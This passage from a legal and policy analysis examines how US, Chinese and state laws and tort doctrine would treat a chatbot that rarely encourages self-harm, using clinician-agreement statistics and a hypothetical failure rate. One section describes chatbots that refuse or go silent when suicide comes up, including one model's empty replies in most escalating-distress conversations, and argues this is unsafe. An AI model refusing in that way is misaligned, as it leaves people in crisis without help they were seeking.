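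The product fails an absolute-incapability standard under either definition, because even two failures are too many. The definition still matters because it determines whether the operator has to remove only the two blatant failures or every reply that concedes too much to a hopeless user, which is a different engineering task.

### How far clinicians agree

Someone still has to judge whether a reply meets a written definition. Rein and colleagues had three licensed clinicians independently grade replies to 75 of their conversations, marking whether each reply met a set of specific criteria (2,908 in all). On average, any two clinicians gave the same answer 83.4% of the time.

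Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who both answer "met" most of the time will often coincide even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The clinicians' raw agreement was 83.4% and their κ was 0.64, which implies chance agreement of about 54%: (0.834 − 0.539) / (1 − 0.539) = 0.64.

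Under the criteria closest to encouragement, a reply had to avoid dangerous or harmful suggestions. Two clinicians agreed on these criteria 84.4% of the time, but κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.387. Replies met the criteria about 85% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%. When chance agreement is that high, κ can be low even if raters usually agree. Rein and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided results and was 0.79.

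That is reassuring about the replies in general but less so about the bad ones. The same figures imply that when one clinician marked a harmlessness criterion as failed, a second agreed only about half the time, and a law against encouragement depends on those judgments.

The same clinicians agreed far less on a vaguer question. When they rated the safety of 492 individual chatbot turns on a three-point scale, their agreement was barely better than chance (κ ≈ 0.03), and Rein and colleagues withdrew the ratings.

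Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found a similar problem with general scales. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies from four language models on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of harm. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. Only replies about hallucinations were more disputed than those about suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

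In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their differences. One first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was satisfied if it could not. Another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. The third wanted replies to account for culture and include an explicit reminder that the chatbot was not a professional, and gave 92% of them the same low score for setting boundaries. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training would not remove such disagreements, because they come from different clinical philosophies.

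Their evidence is weaker on whether a reply encourages self-harm. The panel had only three psychiatrists, and the intraclass correlation falls when replies are similar, as those from mainstream models may well be. Most of the eight qualities, such as empathy, also have little to do with encouraging self-harm. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) offers contrary evidence on safety, since clinicians comparing replies from two models agreed with each other more about which was safer than about which they preferred overall.

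Rein and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement among their clinicians to unclear instructions. Their guidelines did not specify, for example, whether a reply had to name the user's distress or could simply act on it. A detailed definition with worked examples should therefore help graders agree on what counts as encouragement too, though it won't settle every case. It will help more with the narrow definition. Under the broad one, a grader has to guess whether a reply would make self-harm more likely, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' assessments of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance.

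### Why refusing to talk about suicide is not safe

An operator could try to avoid all these judgments by having its chatbot refuse whenever suicide comes up. AB 1064 would have given operators a reason to do this, because it penalized encouragement but not omissions, and it separately prohibited therapy without professional supervision. A long supportive conversation would therefore have carried a legal risk that a refusal would not.

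Clinicians have good reasons to dislike the idea. Jafari and colleagues warn that a person in distress may find a refusal invalidating, and that in a crisis it may leave them without the help they need until they reach someone. One of their psychiatrists described replies so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. People with little access to professional care may be harmed the most. Rein and colleagues, citing a test based on Australian mental health ethics, write that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help.

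Neither team tracked what real users did after a refusal, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The concern is still plausible, particularly for teenagers. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear that a health provider will tell their parents. A teenager who confides in a chatbot for that reason may have nobody else to ask for help. Ofcom takes a broad view of encouragement, but it says that children should be able to get responsible information and support about suicidal thoughts.

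A model can also refuse the wrong people. One model in DistressBench returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which a user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test for harmful statements alone would have passed all of these empty replies.

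## Laws that ask for reasonable measures, or punish knowledge or intent

Unlike AB 1064, most chatbot laws and bills require proof of something beyond the chatbot's behavior, such as carelessness, an injury or a guilty state of mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states in 2026.

A hypothetical case shows how much a law's wording matters. A companion chatbot has good safeguards and its operator has tested it thoroughly, but it still encourages self-harm in one of every million conversations with children at risk of suicide. If it has ten million such conversations a year, it will encourage self-harm in about ten of them. One of those ten children is then injured.

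The table runs from the strictest wording to the most lenient.

| Law or bill | Status | Key wording | What the other side must prove | Is one harmful reply a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since July 15, 2026 | No content that "encourages, glorifies, or implies self-harm or suicide" | That the service produced it | Yes, on its face |
| New York S 9051 | Passed both houses in 2026; apparently now law | No "unsafe features" for minors, including outputs that endorse or promote suicide | The output, and that the operator knew the user was a minor | Possibly |
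| New York S 5668 | In committee | Operator "may not disclaim liability" for harmful information that leads to bodily harm | The information, the injury and the link between them | Only if it causes injury |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start July 1, 2027 | "Reasonable measures to prevent" encouragement of self-harm | That the measures fell short; a family must also prove resulting harm | No |
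| California SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | "A protocol for preventing the production of" self-harm content | That the operator had no real protocol, and an injury as a result | No |
| Federal GUARD Act | Sent to the full Senate in May 2026 | "Knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that the chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors | The operator's knowledge or recklessness | Not by itself |
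| Texas's AI governance act | In force since January 1, 2026 | No system that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm | Intent | No |

### Flat prohibitions in China and New York

China's rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, for adults as well as children. Neither Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), which sets out the prohibition in Article 8, nor City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), includes an exception for a provider that took care. All ten replies in the example therefore look like violations. The prohibition seems to cover even replies that hurt nobody, because the penalty article sets a separate, higher fine for cases in which harm results. A provider might argue otherwise, since the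 clause describes the forbidden content as damaging users' physical health.

The penalties are mild. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities begin with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. They can add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the provider refuses or the case is serious, and 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (up to about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. Other articles presuppose failures. In City-Yuwa's translation, they require providers to find and correct systematic errors, and to step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user is clearly about to attempt suicide. Latham & Watkins advise that compliance in practice means measures such as output filtering and checks on training data.

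A Chinese regulator would probably respond to ten failures in ten million conversations by demanding a fix. An operator can tolerate an absolute prohibition enforced this way. AB 1064 combined similarly absolute wording with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, which is much harsher.

New York's S 9051 also targets the output itself. The version that the New York State Senate published as S 9051-A lists outputs that endorse, promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm among its forbidden features. The protection applies to users whom the operator actually knows to be minors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the attorney general can enforce it. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker, listed the bill in August as having passed the legislature, and it appears to be the New York law on "unsafe"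 features that Levy described.

The meaning of "feature" determines whether ten stray replies would break this law. An operator could argue that a feature is something the chatbot does regularly, much as a lenient court might have read "capable of" in AB 1064 as "prone to". A prosecutor would answer that the legislature listed outputs and that the chatbot produced one of them.

### New York's proposal on liability for injuries

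People often describe another New York bill, S 5668, as a strict-liability proposal. Strict liability means that someone must pay for a harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Under the New York State Senate's text, a chatbot's proprietor "may not disclaim liability of any kind" where the chatbot gives "materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information" that results in bodily harm, including self-harm. If this creates strict liability, the family of the injured child in the example would have to prove only that the reply was harmful and led to the injury. The operator's excellent test results would be no defense. The other nine children would have no claim under this provision.

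The bill is oddly worded, though. A rule that a company may not disclaim liability could mean only that it can't use a warning or its terms of service to escape liability under some other law. The family would then still have to prove negligence or a defective product. The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, describes it on the New York State Senate website as imposing liability, which supports the stricter reading, but a court would start with the words of the bill.

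The bill may never become law. The last action listed on BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, is its referral to a committee on January 7, 2026. The bill would also have the attorney general define "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" for complying with its other duties, taking account of a company's size and resources, so even this proposal isn't strict in every part.

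### California's SB 1119

After the veto, California adopted SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The legislature named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and passed it 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, was one of its three authors.

SB 1119 lists fourteen unwanted behaviors, up from six in AB 1064. They include encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from sharing health or safety concerns with a suitable adult, expressing romantic interest and flattering the child excessively. But the operator must take "reasonable measures to prevent" each behavior, not guarantee that it never occurs. A reply that encourages self-harm is evidence that the measures may have been inadequate, and the operator can respond with evidence that they were adequate.

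The law doesn't define "reasonable", and courts will probably borrow from negligence law. The operator in the example would point to its low failure rate and its testing, which should count for a lot but wouldn't settle the matter. If all ten failures came late in very long conversations, a weakness that OpenAI has acknowledged in its own product, and a simple limit on conversation length would have prevented eight of them, a prosecutor could say that the operator had skipped an obvious precaution despite its low overall failure rate. An operator with a higher failure rate might still comply if nobody yet knew how to do better.

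SB 1119 is much less flexible about requirements that ordinary software can meet. Unless a parent changes the settings, the operator must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications. Memory between conversations is also off by default, although 16- and 17-year-olds may have it if the operator adds controls that keep its safety measures from degrading. An operator can guarantee these limits and default settings, and the time limits also reduce very long conversations.

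Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argued a month before SB 1119 was signed that lawmakers should favor parental controls and targeted safeguards over content restrictions carried over from social media bills. The law uses both approaches. An operator can avoid most of its requirements by excluding children, and then mainly has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so.

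#### The crisis protocol

An operator that admits children must also have a documented protocol to "mitigate any material risk" that the chatbot will generate a statement promoting suicide or self-harm to a child. The law doesn't say what makes a risk material. A one-in-a-million failure rate sounds immaterial, but with enough use it could mean ten expected failures a year, which sounds material because any of them could contribute to a death.

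The answer may not matter much, because SB 1119 prescribes part of the protocol. The protocol must provide a timely and clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line or, unless this could seriously endanger the child, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's.

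Unlike AB 1064, this part of the law covers failures to act, so an operator can't satisfy it with a chatbot that goes silent whenever suicide comes up. But the duty to notify a parent or connect the child begins only when the operator "determines" that a threat exists. If the system doesn't detect the threat, that duty never begins, and a family would have to argue that the protocol itself was inadequate.

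#### The risk assessment, and a duty that disappeared

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator that admits children must document a risk assessment. The operator must summarize the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm", which includes reasonably foreseeable physical harm, and describe the methods used. If it relied only on public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run, it must justify that choice. It must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it has identified. The largest operators must later undergo independent audits.

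SB 1119 doesn't set a maximum failure rate. The operator in the example can record a failure rate of one in a million and still release the product if it has taken reasonable precautions. Under AB 1064, the same record would have been close to an admission that the operator had broken the law. The new law therefore makes it less legally risky to look for failures and record them. Operators still have some reason not to look, because the duty to mitigate covers only the risks that the assessment identifies, and a less thorough assessment identifies fewer. But an operator that did a poor assessment would still have a separate duty to take reasonable measures against the fourteen behaviors.

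An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk of a covered harm" to a minor, according to an official summary reproduced by CalMatters (2026). The final text does not include this duty. Under that duty, a prosecutor could have challenged the product as a whole, arguing that ten failures a year were too many for a chatbot that did children little good, even if each precaution was sensible. That argument is harder to make under the final text, where compliance depends on the operator's measures.

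Earlier versions would also have required operators to assess the likelihood of harm to children. Under the final text, operators must summarize whatever evaluations they did, so an operator could probably comply without estimating how often its chatbot encourages self-harm.

#### What prosecutors and families can recover

Under SB 1119, the attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. They have to prove at least negligence to get any penalty. The attorney general can also ask for an injunction.

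The maximum penalty depends on who counts as an "affected child", which the law does not define. Suppose the ten failures in the example did result from negligence. The maximum would be $50,000 if only the children who received the replies count, but an operator with 100,000 child users in California could owe $500 million if every child who used the inadequately protected product counts. The larger amount is still a fifth of what AB 1064 could have cost an operator of the same size.

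A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue for damages, legal fees and an injunction, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Emotional harm qualifies only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Punitive damages, which were in earlier versions, are no longer available. Families can sue over the listed behaviors, the crisis protocol and the default settings, but not over a missing risk assessment.

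Because the injury must come "as a result of a violation," a family has to show that the operator failed to take a reasonable measure and that this failure led to the child's injury. If the operator in the example took every reasonable measure, the injured child gets nothing under SB 1119, even though the chatbot encouraged self-harm. The family could still bring claims under other laws, because SB 1119 leaves those remedies in place.

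SB 1119 gives families some help with evidence. An operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years if it has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or if it knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

### SB 243 and the laws modeled on it

SB 243, the narrower law from 2025, protects adults as well as children. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. SB 1119 kept this duty but deleted SB 243's extra requirements for users known to be minors.

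The operator's duty is to maintain the protocol, even though "preventing" sounds absolute. A failure that occurs despite a real protocol is not a violation, so the operator in the example complies. The law barely specifies how good the protocol has to be. A plaintiff could argue that an operator doesn't "maintain" a protocol it has written but doesn't follow, but a mediocre one that it does follow would probably be enough. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

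Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's law requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation with a referral. People can sue under it for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). If a court treated each missed referral as a violation, the law could penalize these omissions more heavily than encouraging self-harm.

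### Knowledge, recklessness and intent

The GUARD Act, a federal bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would make it a crime to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide or injure themselves. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. The bill's text on the federal site GovInfo sets a fine of up to $250,000 per offense. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, and the tracking site Bill Sponsor lists no floor vote.

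The committee changed the verbs in the original bill, also on Bill Sponsor, which referred to a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide and set a maximum fine of $100,000. The new version has a higher fine but covers less. "Solicits" suggests direct urging, and "induces" may require that the child acted on the reply. A chatbot that tells a child it respects a decision to die may not have solicited or induced suicide.

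The knowledge test creates a problem for careful operators. The operator in the example has measured its failure rate, so it knows that about ten children a year will get a reply that encourages self-harm. If those replies also amount to solicitation, on a literal reading the operator is offering a chatbot that it knows solicits minors to self-harm. A competitor that never tested its chatbot would know less, though a prosecutor could call its ignorance reckless.

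A court would probably reject the literal reading of the law. Carmakers know that a few of their brakes will fail, and prosecutors don't normally treat that kind of statistical knowledge as a crime. "Solicits" can also mean what a chatbot tends to do, and one reply in a million doesn't show a tendency. Thorough testing and good safeguards are strong evidence against recklessness because they suggest the operator took the risk seriously. The operator would most likely avoid conviction, but it would be relying more on the court's good sense than on the text of the law.

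A separate part of the GUARD Act would require operators to verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. A company could violate these requirements even if its chatbot never said anything harmful.

Texas requires intent, the highest level of fault in any of these laws. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, including suicide. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem, and families can't sue under it. A court can impose a penalty of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix. The act also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, so it gives operators no reason to avoid testing.

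The operator in the example has not broken the Texas rule, because nobody wanted the chatbot to encourage self-harm. An operator whose chatbot failed once in a hundred conversations wouldn't have broken it either, if carelessness was the only cause.

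## Reasonable safety and feasible alternative designs in tort law

A family can sue a chatbot operator under tort law, the mostly judge-made law on compensation for injuries, even if no statute covers chatbots. The parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine both brought tort claims. Courts have spent more than a century deciding how safe cars, ladders and machine tools have to be. They usually require reasonable safety, and have rarely required a product to be incapable of hurting anyone. Much also depends on what each side has to prove.

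### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The best-known attempt to define "reasonable" came out of a shipping accident. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after hitting a tanker, while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of a breakaway, P, the loss it would cause, L, and the burden of preventing it, B. An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

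B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the right-hand side is the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a year with people at risk of suicide, and one in 1,000 contains a failure. That makes 10,000 failures a year. A new safeguard would cut the rate to one in 10,000, or 1,000 failures a year. Suppose also that one failure in 10,000 leads to a death or injury valued at $10 million, which is roughly the size of figure that US agencies use for preventing a death. The safeguard prevents 9,000 failures, so the expected saving is

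9,000 × 1/10,000 × $10 million = $9 million a year

The burden includes the harm a safeguard causes as well as the cost of running it. Say the safeguard costs $2 million a year to run and wrongly shuts down one in a hundred of the at-risk conversations, cutting off users the chatbot was helping. If each wrongful shutdown has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $10 million loss, the expected cost of false alarms is $1 million a year. The total burden is then $3 million, which is less than the safeguard saves, so an operator that leaves it out is negligent. But if the safeguard wrongly shuts down one conversation in ten, the false alarms alone cost $10 million, which is more than it saves.

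The safeguard still leaves 1,000 failures a year, with an expected loss of $1 million. A second safeguard that eliminated all of them would be worth at most $1 million a year, so the Hand formula would not require it if it cost $5 million. On its strictest reading, AB 1064 would have banned the product until someone eliminated those failures, regardless of cost.

The least supported number in the example is the chance that a failure leads to a death, which nobody has measured. If that chance is one in 1,000, the first safeguard would be worth $90 million a year. If it is one in 100,000, the safeguard would be worth $900,000 a year, less than it costs to run.

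Juries rarely see the formula. Judges instead tell them to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. Jurors can react badly to a company that put a price on lives. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, after evidence that Ford knew of the danger and had left out inexpensive fixes. An operator that makes this kind of calculation should expect a plaintiff's lawyer to present it to a jury.

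### Defective design

Product liability law focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct, which is the focus of negligence law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and if omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

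The plaintiff has to prove both that a reasonable alternative design was available and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under the Restatement's commentary, a court can consider the alternative's cost, its effect on the product's usefulness, and how much it would narrow consumers' choices. An alternative that removes one danger but creates another just as large doesn't qualify. A narrow exception covers products so dangerous and so useless that nobody should sell them in any form, such as exploding cigars. A general-purpose chatbot is too useful for that exception, though a plaintiff could try to apply it to an app that offers romantic role-play to twelve-year-olds.

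California is more generous to plaintiffs. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the state's Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

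That second rule puts the burden of proof on the operator, so if the evidence on benefits and risks is evenly balanced, the family wins in California but loses under the Restatement. This could easily decide a chatbot case, because the operator has the model, the test results and the records of other users' conversations, while a family would have to pay experts to build and test an alternative.

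The consumer expectations test is simpler, but the court later limited it. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), a driver suffered severe ankle injuries when a wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a collision and pushed the floor inward. The court held that such a case requires weighing risks and benefits, because few drivers know how a car's frame should behave in a particular crash. Consumer expectations are enough only where everyday experience gives people a clear minimum standard, such as that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight.

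Both sides can use *Soule* in a chatbot case. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a Minnesota law journal article, the Raines allege that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A parent who knows nothing about language models can still expect a homework assistant not to help a child plan a suicide. OpenAI can answer that replies late in a months-long conversation result from technical trade-offs that no ordinary user understands. The Raines' argument seems stronger when a reply plainly urges suicide, and OpenAI's seems stronger when a reply only validates despair or misses a hint.

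If a court does allow the consumer expectations test, a low failure rate may not help the operator much. Jurors who decide that parents expect a chatbot never to tell a child to die could find a defect from one such reply. This would come close to a standard of absolute incapability, except that the family would still have to prove that the reply caused an injury. It may also become harder to prove that parents expect this, since many have now read that chatbots sometimes say terrible things.

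A plaintiff might also call the harmful reply a manufacturing defect, since the operator doesn't intend its chatbot to encourage suicide. The law is strictest for this kind of defect, because a product that departs from its intended design is defective even if the maker took every possible precaution. The classic example is the rare soda bottle that explodes. A court would probably treat the reply as a consequence of the design instead, because every user gets the same model, and it works the way its maker built it even when it draws an unlikely word.

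### Foreseeable misuse and the limits of strict liability

A design has to allow for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on its chairs. Courts have long required carmakers to design for crashes, which is why the driver in *Soule* could sue over the way her car collapsed.

This principle covers much of what teenagers do with chatbots. They lie about their age, present a real question as fiction, and try again after a refusal. Forbidding all of this in the terms of service doesn't make it unforeseeable, since an operator that writes the prohibition has thought of the possibility. In California, misuse defeats a claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it counts as the sole cause of the harm. Lesser misuse can reduce the damages. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine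 worked around its safeguards is therefore hard to sustain as a complete defense, though it might lower an award.

Under the Restatement's commentary, sellers need not guard against every conceivable abuse of their products. An operator would therefore probably not have to guard against a newly invented attack that takes a laboratory's computing power to find.

Strict liability spares the plaintiff from proving carelessness, but the plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective. The California Supreme Court wrote in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978) that strict liability "has never been, and is not now, absolute liability", and that a manufacturer does not guarantee the safety of everyone who uses its product. A carving knife, for example, is not defective merely because it can cut someone, since a knife that couldn't would be useless in a kitchen.

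A careful operator's chatbot might encourage self-harm in one of every million conversations with at-risk children. If no practicable design would have lowered that rate and the chatbot has real benefits, the family of an injured child would probably lose under section 2(b) and California's risk-benefit test. The outcome changes if the operator skipped an obvious precaution, as it does under SB 1119.

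### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as one, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway let Megan Garcia's product liability claims over the death of her son, Sewell, go forward. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that even if what the characters wrote harmed Sewell, those exchanges "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which included the app's failure to confirm users' ages.

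She also allowed the negligence claim, holding that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but she was "not prepared" to treat those words as speech at that stage.

Google didn't operate Character.AI, but the judge allowed claims against it too. If Garcia's allegations were true, Google had supplied a component of the product, the underlying model, and had taken a substantial part in integrating it into the app. A company that only licenses a model to a companion app could face the same argument.

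The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge's distinction between design and expression is illusory. In his view, nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and its design is a form of expression. He also argues that the First Amendment bars governments from requiring age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them.

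His first objection is persuasive for some features and weak for others. A rule that a chatbot must not agree with a user who feels hopeless restricts words, whatever its legal label. But a two-hour limit or a switch that turns off memory works the same way whatever the user is discussing. Plaintiffs who want their claims to survive the judge's distinction therefore have a reason to focus on such designs.

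The *Garcia* ruling carries limited weight. One trial judge issued it under Florida law, and she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case along with similar suits from other states, which *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) lists as New York, Texas and Colorado. Because they settled, no jury or appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

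OpenAI is making the same objection in California, where it describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Earlier decisions on social media are divided. In 2023 one California court dismissed a negligent design claim because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state examined individual features to see which resembled products. The families may not need to win this argument, since negligence also applies to services.

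OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people publish. That protection fits chatbots poorly because the operator's own system generates the replies.

### Alternative designs for a chatbot

A plaintiff who relies on an alternative design generally must show that it was practicable when the conversations took place, that it would have made the product safer overall, and that it would probably have prevented the injury. In California the operator must justify the design it chose, but plaintiffs usually propose an alternative anyway because jurors want to know what the operator should have done.

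National Law Review raises the possibility that feasible-alternative arguments don't suit generative AI. It quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that when such a system does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it makes its choices. If nobody can trace a harmful reply to a particular part of the design, it may be hard to say which part should have been different. This difficulty seems exaggerated. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they could see what happened with and without it. A plaintiff's expert can likewise run the same thousand conversations with and without a safeguard and count the failures. Several of the obvious alternatives are also ordinary software around the model.

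The simplest alternative is to end or redirect the conversation. A plaintiff would have to show that the operator's system had enough warning to act and that acting would probably have changed the outcome. The Raines' allegations are strong on the first point, because they claim that OpenAI's monitoring tracked their son's decline. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for talk of self-harm. This is good evidence that blocking was technically possible but weaker evidence that it was wise, because a person cut off in a crisis, unlike one refused a song lyric, may be left with nobody to talk to. A redirect that keeps the conversation open while connecting the user to a person is easier to defend as the better design.

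A crisis classifier is a program that scores conversations for signs of suicide risk. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user at risk, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations it will correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real. Whether this is a fatal flaw, as an operator will argue, depends on what an alarm does. Calling the police 9,990 times by mistake would be terrible, but showing a crisis line number 9,990 times would impose almost no burden. The plaintiff also has to show that the classifier would have caught the conversation in question. A 90% detection rate helps, unless the classifier usually misses conversations of that type, such as those with no explicit mention of suicide.

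Removing persistent memory is feasible because an operator can switch it off, but a plaintiff would also have to prove that doing so would have made a difference. That would require evidence that stored notes shaped the harmful replies, for instance because the chatbot drew on weeks of confidences to present itself as the only one who understood the user. If the harmful replies all came within one long conversation, turning off memory between conversations would not have changed them. Memory can also make a chatbot safer, as when OpenAI's safety summaries carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. A court might prefer an alternative design that keeps those warnings and discards other stored notes.

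A plaintiff can also compare the operator's chatbot with a competitor's. If the competitor's fails a tenth as often on the same test, the operator will find it hard to argue that nothing better was possible. For the comparison to be fair, the competitor's product must have been available at the time, since a 2026 model is weak evidence of what a company could have done in 2024. The test must resemble the user's own conversations and apply the same definition of failure to both products. The two products must also do similar jobs, because a chatbot that refuses every personal topic will do well on a self-harm test but be useless as a companion. Current models differ enough on published tests that plaintiffs will try this argument.

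Evidence that a chatbot is no worse than anyone else's is useful to its operator but doesn't guarantee a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Hardly any tugs carried reliable radios then, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### The suits against OpenAI

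*Raine* has not reached a jury, and no court has decided whether ChatGPT was defective. In February 2026 a judge ordered that it and eleven other cases proceed together in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of them, and the Volokh Conspiracy blog post *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five were wrongful death claims and two involved minors. *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, by the litigation group Tech Justice Law, describes the common issue as whether GPT-4o was a defective product. Trying that question for many users together should make it easier to compare what happened to them.

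The coordinated cases have progressed slowly. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects the four suits to join the coordinated cases.

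A federal judge refused OpenAI's request to pause a related case, which involves harm to others as well as a suicide, until the California cases finish. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, the judge said that failure to warn depends on which specific risks the company knew about, and that the risk of harm to others may differ from the risk of self-harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, sued on behalf of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The difference between the two risks could hurt OpenAI in the suicide cases, because that defense is harder to make when a user repeatedly told the chatbot that he was thinking of killing himself.

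Recent social media trials suggest that juries are willing to hold software companies responsible. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found prominent platforms liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

### Hindsight and inconsistent juries

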